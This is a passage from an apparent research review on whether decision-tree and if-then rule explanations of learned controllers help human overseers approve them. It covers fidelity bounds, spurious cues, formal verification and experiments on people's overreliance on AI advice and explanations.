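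Fidelity also doesn't measure how much each mistake matters. Bastani and colleagues proved this with a corridor-like example. In a version with 300 time steps, the best controller walks left and turns through a door just before the end, where it collects 300 points. Another controller makes only one wrong move, missing the door, so it agrees with the best controller 99.7 per cent of the time but scores nothing. A third walks right and collects more than 299 points at the other end, although it agrees with the best controller only 0.3 per cent of the time.

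Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, calculated what a decision tree's fidelity to a network guarantees about safety. They extracted trees from the networks controlling five simulated drones, and the trees matched the networks' actions in 97.9 per cent of 20,000 test cases. Using a checking program, they estimated that drones following the trees would collide in 0.3 per cent of runs, below their limit of 1 per cent.

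To extend this result to the networks, they proved that the networks' collision probability is at most *p* + *H*ε, where *p* is the trees' collision probability, *H* is the number of steps in a run and ε is the share of states in which tree and network disagree. The bound allows for the worst case, in which any disagreement could cause a collision. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 0.021, *H*ε is 4.2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound places no limit on the networks' collision probability. To guarantee that the networks stayed under the 1 per cent limit, the trees would have needed a fidelity of about 99.997 per cent.

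Farooq and Iqbal therefore also simulated the original networks, which caused collisions in 0.2 per cent of 10,000 runs. The trees had given a good estimate of this rate because only 7 per cent of their disagreements with the networks occurred when another drone was within two cells. The fidelity figure would have been the same if all the disagreements had occurred with another drone that close.

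### Correlated cues

When two inputs change together, such as the obstacle's distance and its infrared echo, the fitting program cannot determine which one the controller uses. If it picks the wrong one, the error shows only when one input changes without the other.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that a learning agent can play ordinary two-player Pong well by watching the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. This works because the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so the vertical positions of paddle and ball have a correlation above 99 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

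Importance maps, the usual explanations for such agents, did not reveal this. These maps highlight the parts of the picture that affect an agent's decision. Here they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a competent player.

Delfosse and colleagues built agents that work with named objects and relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and choose actions through a decision tree extracted with VIPER. The tree for Pong used the distance between the two paddles. To test whether this mattered, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both their agents and ordinary neural networks dropped to the level of random play. When they removed the opponent from the agents' inputs, the resulting agents could play both versions of the game.

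They describe the problem as previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported a sign of it. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball did no better than random against a human or an opponent that tracked it only part of the time. The researchers suspected that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

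Suppose an overseer of one of these agents had read the rule "If the ball is above your paddle, move up". Good players do this, and the rule would probably have predicted most of the agent's moves. The overseer could have watched a thousand ordinary games without finding a reason to doubt the rule.

The Pong case is also good evidence for rules, since the tree revealed what the importance maps had not. But the tree controlled the agent the researchers were inspecting, so it had to show the inputs the agent used. The researchers also knew enough about Pong to find a rule about the opponent's paddle odd.

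A tree fitted to a separate network may depend on different inputs. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, extracted a tree from a network that reroutes electricity in a simulated grid. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of test states, but it depended mainly on how the grid's parts were connected, while the network depended mainly on how close the power lines were to their limits. The researchers note that engineers think about switching in terms of connections, so the tree may be easier for them to audit, but its rules could fail if the same connections occurred under different electrical conditions. An engineer could therefore find the tree's rules sensible and still learn little about how the network chooses its actions.

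### What machines can check

These problems are one reason to have machines do the checking, and rules make that easier. When the rules are the controller, a program can search all the runs they permit for a failure. For the one-player Pong game, Bastani and colleagues wrote the tree, the ball's movement and the allowed starting positions as one logical formula. Z3 then searched for values that would make the player lose. If none exist, the tree never loses.

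After Z3 found the losing start, the researchers added a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that situation. Z3 proved that the repaired tree never loses, and each check took less than five seconds. Networks are harder to check than trees. In a separate test on Atari Pong, the researchers picked five points and measured how far the inputs at each could change before the chosen action changed. This took under three seconds per point for a tree. For a network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the points, and the program had not finished the fifth after an hour.

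A proof of this kind requires a mathematical model of the controller's surroundings. Bastani and colleagues had none for the Atari version, so they could not prove that their tree played it correctly. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, they simplified the physics, and their proof covered only the first ten time steps. The overseer also has to choose the right property to prove, because a proof that the fast robot always brakes at 2 metres would be correct but useless.

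Some methods remove the gap between rules and controller. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) describes trees that grow until they match a controller in every state of its model. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tree that correctly sorts every state by risk level. Fidelity is then 100 per cent without sampling, but the model may still leave out grey pallets.

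Exact trees can be too large to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER because, although anyone can look up the rules behind a given action, people can't work through a deep tree themselves. Farooq and Iqbal, whose trees had about 1,800 tests per drone, suggest that auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes around the decisions that can lead to collisions, which is less than 1 per cent of the tree. Reducing the depth from 15 to 10 made the trees smaller but lowered their fidelity from 97.9 to 91.2 per cent. How well people can check even short rules has to be tested in experiments.

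When the rules are only an approximation, engineers can use them to plan tests of the real controller. In their review, Mazouni and colleagues describe one suitable technique, metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes something that shouldn't affect the output and checks that the output stays the same. The tool DeepRoad tests self-driving systems this way by adding rain or snow to road images. The blind-spot robot's rule depends only on distance, so repainting a pallet grey should make no difference. A tester who tries this will find the fault at once, without 598 random samples.

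The same review covers two other alternatives to random sampling. Genetic algorithms repeatedly alter and combine test situations, keeping the most promising ones, to steer the search towards failures. Another tool, ProVe, divides the whole range of possible inputs and calculates what share of it violates a stated requirement. That share doesn't depend on which situations occurred in the recorded runs, so a situation isn't left out just because it is rare.

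### Measures of quality in current research

Most extraction methods try only to match the original controller's behaviour, according to *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026). Recent studies usually also report how well the extracted rules perform. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) records fidelity but relies mainly on whether the extracted tree can maintain balance for 1,000 steps in each of 50 trials. *ReShap* (2026) reports both fidelity and reward, and includes a small study of human readers.

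| Source | Match with the controller | Performance | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | Mean squared error | Reward relative to the original | Number of parameters; a language model's assessment |
| *ReShap* | Share of matching actions | Reward | Readers' answers, time taken and trust ratings |
| *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* | Agreement on the force applied | Success at balancing | Stability and complexity |
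| Farooq and Iqbal | Share of matching actions | 18 safety and task requirements | Simulation of the original networks |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds | Share of matching actions | Reward and survival time | Importance of each input |

Performance is the right thing to measure if the extracted rules will run the system, but it can mislead if the network stays in charge. Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree kept the simulated grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 37 for the network it was extracted from. An overseer who approved the network because of the tree's results would expect it to succeed far more often than it does. The tree's good average also hid a lapse in one successful trial, when it briefly loaded a power line to more than 120 per cent of its limit.

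Other measures assess the explanation as a piece of writing. In *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026) score explanations on conciseness (few conditions), consistency (similar results when the program runs again) and strictness (few alternatives joined by "or"). They also measure accuracy, which is how well an explanation separates the trained robot's runs from runs with random movements.

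One of Yuasa and colleagues' robots had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. Their method's explanation was 99 per cent accurate and gave the correct goal, but it left out the requirement to keep the gripper off the obstacle. They think the recorded runs probably contained too few cases of the gripper touching the obstacle. A rival method's explanation, also 99 per cent accurate, included the obstacle but left out the target. Accuracy could not show that either explanation was incomplete, and an explanation scores better on conciseness when it has fewer conditions, whether or not the missing ones matter.

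Yuasa and colleagues leave testing with people to future work. In *ReShap*'s human study, participants answered four questions about a decision tree, each based on a set of input values, and rated their trust. Correct answers to such questions show that someone can follow the tree, but an overseer of the fast robot could do that perfectly and still approve the robot.

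## Experiments on following AI advice with and without explanations

In most experiments on AI explanations, participants consider one case at a time, such as an apartment, a patient's record or a used car. They see an AI system's answer and decide whether to follow it. Some of the advice is wrong, and usually only some of the participants get explanations. Only one of these experiments, on insulin advice, used if-then rules, and none asked participants to approve a controller. But they are the largest body of evidence on the subject, and they measure how people behave.

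### Apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight that participants could see. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

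For each of 12 test apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. People who saw the weights also corrected the two inflated prices less than people who saw only the prices. The weights were an entirely faithful explanation, because the model calculated its prices from them. As with the fast robot's braking rule, people could know exactly what the system would do and still not notice that the result was bad.

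The researchers got much the same results in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels. They suspected that people overlooked the unusual apartments because the weights gave them too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

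An approval process could copy that remedy by flagging any operating condition outside the range in which a rule was tested, such as the fast robot's top speed. But somebody has to know what counts as unusual. A program can easily find apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, whereas nobody would flag grey pallets for the blind-spot robot unless they already suspected that contrast mattered.

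### Right advice and wrong advice

The apartment model was more accurate than its users, which is common in these experiments and makes average accuracy hard to interpret. If the advice is usually better than people's own judgement, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their average accuracy, even if they are no better at spotting mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) by choosing tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. As Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) recount in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, adding explanations to the AI's answers did not improve decisions; people relied more on the answers whether they were right or wrong. Several recent experiments therefore report results for right and wrong advice separately.

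In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students 15 cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 points among five possible drugs, first on their own and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Half of the students also saw GPT-4o's written reasoning. GPT-4o answered 73.4 per cent of the questions in the test bank correctly, while the students averaged 61.7 per cent on a preliminary test.

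For *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. Participants received advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that 75 per cent of it was right. Half the participants also got a written explanation. Half, assigned independently of that, saw the model's separate assessments based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone.

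Orson Xu of Columbia University led a third experiment, published in the journal Nature Medicine in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. The participants were 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, they saw an AI's prediction about an image of a skin condition, either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a language model's explanation. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), from the health-technology news site DHInsights, gives figures for the lay participants.

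| Experiment | What some participants got besides the advice | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, first experiment | The model's weights | No significant change in following it | Less correction of large errors |
| Khanna and colleagues | Written reasoning | Points on the correct drug rose from 87.4 to 93.7 | Points on the correct drug fell from 14.3 to 9.4 |
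| Mishra and colleagues | Written explanation | Following it rose from 69.9% to 74.6% | Overriding it went from 40.0% to 37.7% (not significant) |
| Mishra and colleagues | Separate verdicts on photographs and specifications | Following it rose from 69.8% to 74.7% | Overriding it fell from 41.9% to 35.8% |
| Skin images, lay people (DHInsights) | Language model's explanation | Accuracy rose by 13.4%, more than with the prediction alone | Accuracy fell by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for the prediction alone |

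None of these additions helped people deal with wrong advice. The written explanations for used cars may have done no harm, but only a quarter of the advice in that experiment was wrong, so the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval runs from roughly an 8-point fall in overriding to a 4-point rise.

The used-car figures also show that decisions can improve while people remain poor at telling right advice from wrong. Without explanations, participants followed 69.9 per cent of the right advice and 60.0 per cent of the wrong advice, a gap of 9.9 points. With explanations, the gap was 12.3 points, and Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the two gaps. People mainly became more willing to follow the advice. The group that saw the explanations and the separate verdicts did best, with 66.9 per cent correct decisions, but someone who followed every piece of advice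 would have got 75 per cent.

Seeing the separate verdicts made participants less likely to override wrong advice, mainly when the verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the two verdicts matched, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. But when participants could see that the verdicts agreed, they overrode 25.0 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5 per cent when the verdicts were hidden. Seeing a disagreement made almost no difference. An overseer might be similarly reassured by a rule list and a written summary that match, even if the same software produced both from the same test runs.

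Whether explanations help on average depends on how often the advice is right. The medical students gained 6.3 points from explanations when GPT-4o was right and lost 4.9 when it was wrong, for an average gain of 3.3. If those effects stayed the same, explanations would help on average whenever more than 4.9/(6.3 + 4.9), or about 44 per cent, of the advice was right. Any adviser that does better than chance on a two-way choice exceeds that, so a hospital that cared only about the average would show the explanations. That decision changes if wrong prescriptions do much more harm than right ones do good.

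### Who is misled

Explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to students who had started out right. These students gave the correct drug 35.7 points after wrong advice without an explanation and 21.3 points after wrong advice with one. Students who had started out wrong benefited most from explanations of right advice, which raised their points for the correct drug from 74.6 to 88.4. An explanation can therefore lead an overseer to correct a mistake or to drop a valid objection.

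The students trusted GPT-4o too much even without explanations. Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate a perfectly rational student would have to think GPT-4o was to change their answers as much as the real students did. When the advice was right, the figure was 83.9 per cent without explanations and 88.2 per cent with them. GPT-4o's true accuracy was 73 per cent, so explanations account for less than a third of the excess.

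The researchers also expected that stating the AI's uncertainty would protect people. Half the students saw GPT-4o's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70 and 30 per cent, instead of one recommendation. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered these students' scores by 6.6 points, compared with a non-significant 3.1 points for students who saw one recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities amplify the harm. This is doubtful, because the two effects differ by only 3.5 points, with a standard error of roughly 3.2. Among students given wrong advice with an explanation, those who saw probabilities also put more points on the correct drug than those who saw one recommendation (11.6 versus 7.3). One likely reason is that the second choice was sometimes the right one.

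Experience may help people avoid being misled by explanations. In the skin study, DHInsights reports, explanations did not mislead the physicians as they did the lay people. The physicians' accuracy improved by 17.7 per cent with the language model's explanations and by 25.8 per cent with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better when they had explanations. That could help an overseer decide whether to order more tests, even if it didn't make their verdicts more accurate.

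Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* attributes the difference to clinical training, which it says weakens the effect sharply but not completely. But lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians listed the diseases that might explain an image, so the study can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the task. The medical students, who had some training, were clearly misled.

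### Better-sounding reasons

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o's predictions the same and varied how persuasive the explanations sounded. They asked 320 people to judge whether students had passed a course, or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Each group saw no explanation, a neutral one, a persuasive one or an extremely persuasive one. After every case, participants learned whether their answer was right.

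Participants followed the AI significantly more with a neutral explanation than with none, and slightly more with a persuasive one, though that difference fell just short of significance. The increase tapered off with extreme persuasion, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. The researchers had expected people to follow the AI more as the wording became more persuasive. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because people who saw explanations followed more of the wrong predictions as well as more of the right ones, and the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones.

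This looks more like the effect of having any reason at all than of having a very good one. But persuasive wording is different from plausible content. A sensible argument can sound suspicious when it is worded like a sales pitch, and a dry sentence about braking distances can be convincing.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing the effect of an explanation's content. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with an AI whose suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time. Three radiologists rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained, whether or not the suggestion was right. Participants were about 10 per cent more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a mostly correct written explanation than when it came with none. The blind-spot robot's rule can mislead in the same way, since braking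 for obstacles within 2 metres is sensible and the robot often does it.

Poor explanations could be useful. In particular, visual explanations, which highlighted parts of the X-ray, helped participants notice wrong suggestions when the radiologists had rated the explanations as poor. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined this benefit, with people judging the quality of an answer by the quality of its explanation. An editor who tidies up a faulty controller's rules before showing them to an overseer may be removing the only sign that the controller is faulty.

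When the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and highlighting, possibly because the highlighting gave them part of the X-ray to check the text against. They still tended to rank the text-only version highest. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people in the skin study often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. Readers can find little in a vague reason that is false.

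### Advice to reject

Explanations can also cause wrongful rejections. In a field experiment reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025), 228 people made 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals for new ventures. The proposals came from a 2024 health equity competition run by MIT Solve, an initiative that supports social ventures. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. They worked without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with recommendations and written reasons.

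*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that AI recommendations without reasons improved evaluators' decisions. When the AI added reasons, evaluators followed it more, but their decisions were no better than without AI help. They were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, and so turned down ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers think evaluators accepted the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. The team titled an earlier version of the study *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), so its view of the same experiment seems to have changed considerably.

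Of all the advice experiments, this one is most like approving a controller, because each evaluator passed or failed a whole proposal. The bad advice was to reject, so the reasons made evaluators too strict. The worry with controllers is that overseers will be too lenient, and the same tendency would have that effect when a developer supplies the rules, since developers usually want their controllers approved. An automated reviewer that listed plausible objections might instead get sound controllers rejected. The expert panel's verdicts were only opinions, since nobody yet knew which ventures would succeed.

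### The cost of checking

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also got an explanation, which was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

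In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not reliably change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The path let participants check a suggestion by following a line and looking for a wall, rather than by solving the maze.

The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by writing out the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). People with the list accepted more wrong suggestions than people with the highlighted path, and no fewer than people with no explanation. In an exploratory study, they made the mistakes more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, although the group had only 15 people.

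People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for each correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the last study, participants gave up more of their pay to get an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to use. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and that many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task.

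In a simplified form, the account says that an overseer will check a controller if

*p* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the controller is faulty, *L* is the loss from approving a faulty one, and *k* is the cost of a check that would find the fault. If 5 in 100 controllers are faulty and a wrongful approval costs £10,000, checking is worth up to £500 per controller. If only 1 in 1,000 is faulty, it is worth £10. Overseers will therefore check less as controllers get better, unless checking also gets cheaper. Some of this is sensible economy, but an overseer who personally bears little of the loss will check less than the people near the robot would want.

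An explanation helps by lowering *k*, the effort of checking. For the fast robot, a developer could print the stopping distance at top speed next to the braking rule, as in "brakes at 2 metres, needs 2.25 metres to stop". This is like the blue path, and few engineers would miss the problem. The blind-spot robot's rule doesn't make checking easier, because the reader still has to put a grey pallet in front of the robot. The rule might even lower the reader's estimate of *p*, making the check seem unnecessary.

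Unlike most explanations, each maze explanation contained the whole argument for its answer, and the explanation for every wrong answer had a visible flaw. An explanation of why a car is fairly priced can be true in every detail and still not mention that the car is rusty. The written maze directions contained everything needed to find the mistake but took too much effort to apply, and long rule lists may have the same problem.

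Providing sources doesn't always prevent misplaced reliance on AI advice either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions with help from a language model that cited passages from its sources. To limit the reading, the researchers left out questions with more than five cited passages. As the title indicates, the physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

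### Making people think first

Designers can make it harder to accept advice without thinking, instead of making the advice easier to check. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several such measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals and, with an AI's help, replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates to make each meal low-carb. One measure made them wait before seeing the AI's explanation.

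Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but Vasconcelos and colleagues note that it also made people rely less on correct advice. In an approval process, this could mean fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful rejections. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. This is one reason to be careful with trust questionnaires.

A related idea is to ask people for their own answer first. HospiMedica reports that people in the skin study relied more on the AI if they saw an explanation before forming their own view. The improvement in the third apartment experiment also suggests that asking first helps, though it comes from comparing experiments that the researchers ran separately.

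Recording a judgment before seeing advice is not a complete solution. The medical students all distributed their 100 points before they saw any advice, and explanations of wrong advice still drew them away from correct answers. Since every student answered first, the experiment can't show whether the harm would otherwise have been greater. An overseer who writes "needs testing with low-contrast obstacles" before reading the rules may be harder to persuade otherwise than one who writes "probably unsafe", and has at least made a note that others can follow up.

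### From one recommendation to a whole controller

Following correct advice is roughly equivalent to approving a sound controller, and overriding wrong advice to rejecting a faulty one. But a system's advice can be worth following even when the system should not be approved. The used-car adviser was right 75 per cent of the time, more often than its users, so they would have done better to follow it every time. A dealer deciding whether to let it set prices without supervision should probably refuse, because it would misprice one car in four. An explanation that persuades people to rely on this system therefore improves the users' decisions but makes the dealer's worse.

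Approving a faulty controller can also cause the same failure many times. If a robot fails to brake for 1 obstacle in 200 and meets 200 obstacles a day, it will hit something about once a day until somebody stops it. If one decision approves 40 such robots, they will have about 40 collisions a day. Someone who follows one piece of bad advice overpays for one car, then makes a new decision the next time and can be more careful after a bad result.

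Participants in these experiments also had different evidence from an overseer. A participant in the apartment experiment could see that an apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and a medical student had the patient's test results. An overseer has to judge situations that have not happened yet, using the controller's rules and perhaps a sample of runs.

In other ways the overseer is better placed than the used-car buyers, who had a single look at each listing. An overseer can often take a week, order tests and consult someone who knows the warehouse. One serious failure is usually enough to justify a rejection. The overseer can also use a rule to plan tests, whereas an explanation of why one car is fairly priced gives no way to test the system's other answers. Rules might therefore help with approval more than explanations help with single decisions.

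In the advice experiments, the right and wrong answers also come from one system, and participants see many of them, so they can form an impression of how reliable it is. An overseer reviewing a mix of sound and faulty controllers may have to give one verdict on each and never learn whether it was correct. Finally, in most of the experiments, between a fifth and a third of the advice was wrong. If only one controller in a hundred is faulty, an overseer has far less reason to expect a fault and, by the cost-of-checking account, less reason to look for one.

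## Experiments that test if-then rules as explanations

Most of the advice experiments used weights, highlighted images or paragraphs of text as explanations, so their results may not carry over to if-then rules. To isolate the effect of the format, an experimenter has to give people the same advice with rules, with another kind of explanation and with none. A few researchers have done this. Others have tested how well people can work through rules, an ability that limits what an overseer could learn from the rules.

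### What people learn from rules

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2020) compared rules, examples and no explanation in two experiments with 45 people each. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose before a meal. A fictitious system used three facts about the situation, such as the temperature or their hours of sleep, to advise a higher or lower dose than usual.

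The rules gave the fact that decided the advice and the point at which the advice would have changed. In the researchers' illustration, the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. The examples described two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been correct and one where different advice had been correct. Both kinds of explanation covered only one piece of advice, whereas an overseer's rule list is supposed to describe everything a controller does.

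In the first experiment, participants saw 18 situations with the system's advice, then predicted its advice in 30 new situations and picked the fact that would decide it. People who had seen rules were better at picking the deciding fact than people who had seen examples or no explanation (p < .001 for both, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). But the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the advice (p = .264).

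People who had seen rules also felt they understood the system better than people without explanations did (p = .001). Across all participants, however, this feeling had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.007) and no significant correlation with picking the right fact (0.19).

One possible reason the rules didn't improve predictions is that the advice was easy to guess. People without explanations picked the deciding fact almost 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Participants also said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held. The format may have mattered too, because the insulin rules explained both why the system acted as it did and why it didn't act differently. Van der Waa and colleagues note that Lim and colleagues had found that rules help people understand a system,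 especially when they explain why it acted as it did rather than why it didn't act differently.

Participants also had to predict from memory, whereas an overseer can usually consult the rules. Someone who remembers that exercise matters, but not that the cut-off is 17 minutes, can pick the right fact and still predict the wrong advice.

### Working through a rule set

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues gave participants a description of an alien's circumstances, a set of rules describing its food preferences and a list of recommended ingredients. With the rules in front of them, participants decided whether the recommendation fitted. A parallel version used symptoms and drugs. The researchers chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

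The rule sets had 2, 6 or 10 lines. The researchers also varied how often the same conditions appeared and how many new concepts the rules defined. One set defined "windy" as checking the news or coughing, then used it in a later rule. Almost every addition slowed people down, but extra lines and new concepts slowed them much more than repeated conditions did. People seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple lines that each defined a concept for the next.

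The same group extended this work in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). For some questions, people now had to make a recommendation from the rules. For others, they had to judge whether changing one circumstance would change whether a recommendation was right. New concepts again affected performance more than repeated conditions did, for all three kinds of question and for both food and drugs.

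Developers often define concepts to make rules shorter and more natural. A robot's rule set might define a "blocked path" as one with an obstacle within 2 metres, and then include the rule "If the path is blocked, brake". The rule reads well, but the overseer of the fast robot needs the 2-metre figure, which is now on another line. Defined concepts could therefore make a rule set sound more sensible while making its faults harder to find.

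The alien experiments can't show whether people would notice a bad rule, because the right answer was always whatever the rules implied. If the fast robot's rule had been one of the items, a participant told that an obstacle was 1.8 metres away and that the robot braked would have correctly answered that the action fitted the rule. In Fürnkranz and colleagues' terms, these experiments measure comprehensibility and deliberately exclude plausibility. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that what ultimately matters is performance on tasks such as recognising when a system is about to make a mistake, but they started with a simpler task because they could control it better.

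Length may also affect how much people trust an explanation. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support systems by Bussone and colleagues (2015), which found that overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to overreliance. Short or absent explanations prevented overreliance but reduced trust. If long rule lists have the same effect, people would trust them more even though they are harder to check.

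### Rules that cover only some cases

Researchers often generate rule explanations with Anchors, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018. It explains one output of a model by finding conditions under which the model almost always gives that output. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, describe the two figures that come with each rule:

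- Precision is how reliably the rule predicts the model's output in the cases that meet its conditions.
- Coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions.

Suppose a robot's records contain 1,000 encounters with obstacles at less than 2 metres, and Anchors produces the rule "If the obstacle is orange, brake". If 200 of the obstacles were orange and the robot braked for 198 of them, the rule has a precision of 99 per cent and a coverage of 20 per cent. It gives no information about the other 800 encounters, which could include every collision with a grey pallet. The crowd workers in the study by Fürnkranz and colleagues largely ignored coverage. An overseer who did the same would be impressed by the 99 per cent precision and overlook the encounters the rule doesn't cover.

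Precision is also easy to mistake for a measure of quality, but even the fast robot's rule has a precision of 100 per cent.

Low coverage also limits how much such a rule can help people predict a model, since they have to guess wherever the rule doesn't apply. Other formats can help with prediction too. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) report in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that Hase and Bansal (2020) found that computer science students understood a model's decisions better when they saw how important each input was.

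### Following faulty insulin advice

In their second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave the insulin system some wrong cut-offs. For example, a higher dose was correct above 26 degrees, but the system advised one only above 31. A different group of 45 people practised on 18 situations, and the advice was right in 12 of them. After each decision, they learned whether they had chosen correctly. They then made 30 more decisions with the advice and any explanation in view. Overall, 66.7 per cent of the advice was right.

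The faults resembled the fast robot's. The rules accurately described how the system worked, including the numbers that were wrong. Someone who had learned from practice that 28 degrees called for a higher dose could have read the 31-degree cut-off and known when to ignore the advice. The researchers therefore expected rules to improve people's decisions and not to be very persuasive.

People who saw rules (p = .049) or examples (p < .001) followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation. People who saw examples followed it more often than people who saw rules, but this difference was not significant (p = .068). The share of correct decisions did not differ significantly among the three groups (p = .192).

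Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to follow advice even when it is wrong. However, they counted all the advice that people followed, right and wrong together, and following more of the right advice is an improvement. Since there were only two options, anyone who rejected wrong advice made the correct decision. If two-thirds of the advice is right, then:

change in advice followed = (2/3)*R* + (1/3)*W*

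change in correct decisions = (2/3)*R* − (1/3)*W*

*R* is the change in the share of right advice that people follow, and *W* is the change for wrong advice. Suppose rules lead people to follow 10 percentage points more of the advice. If people's accuracy stays the same, *R* is 7.5 points and *W* is 15, so they have become worse at telling right advice from wrong. If their accuracy rises by 5 points, *R* is 11.25 and *W* is 7.5, so they have become slightly better. With 15 people in each group, the experiment was probably too small to distinguish between these two cases.

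The result for rules is also fragile, since its p-value of .049 is barely below the usual threshold of .05. The researchers excluded as an outlier one person in the rules group who followed the advice only a third of the time. Including this person would have lowered the group's average. The exclusion changed the outcome of the analysis, and the researchers report only the results after it.

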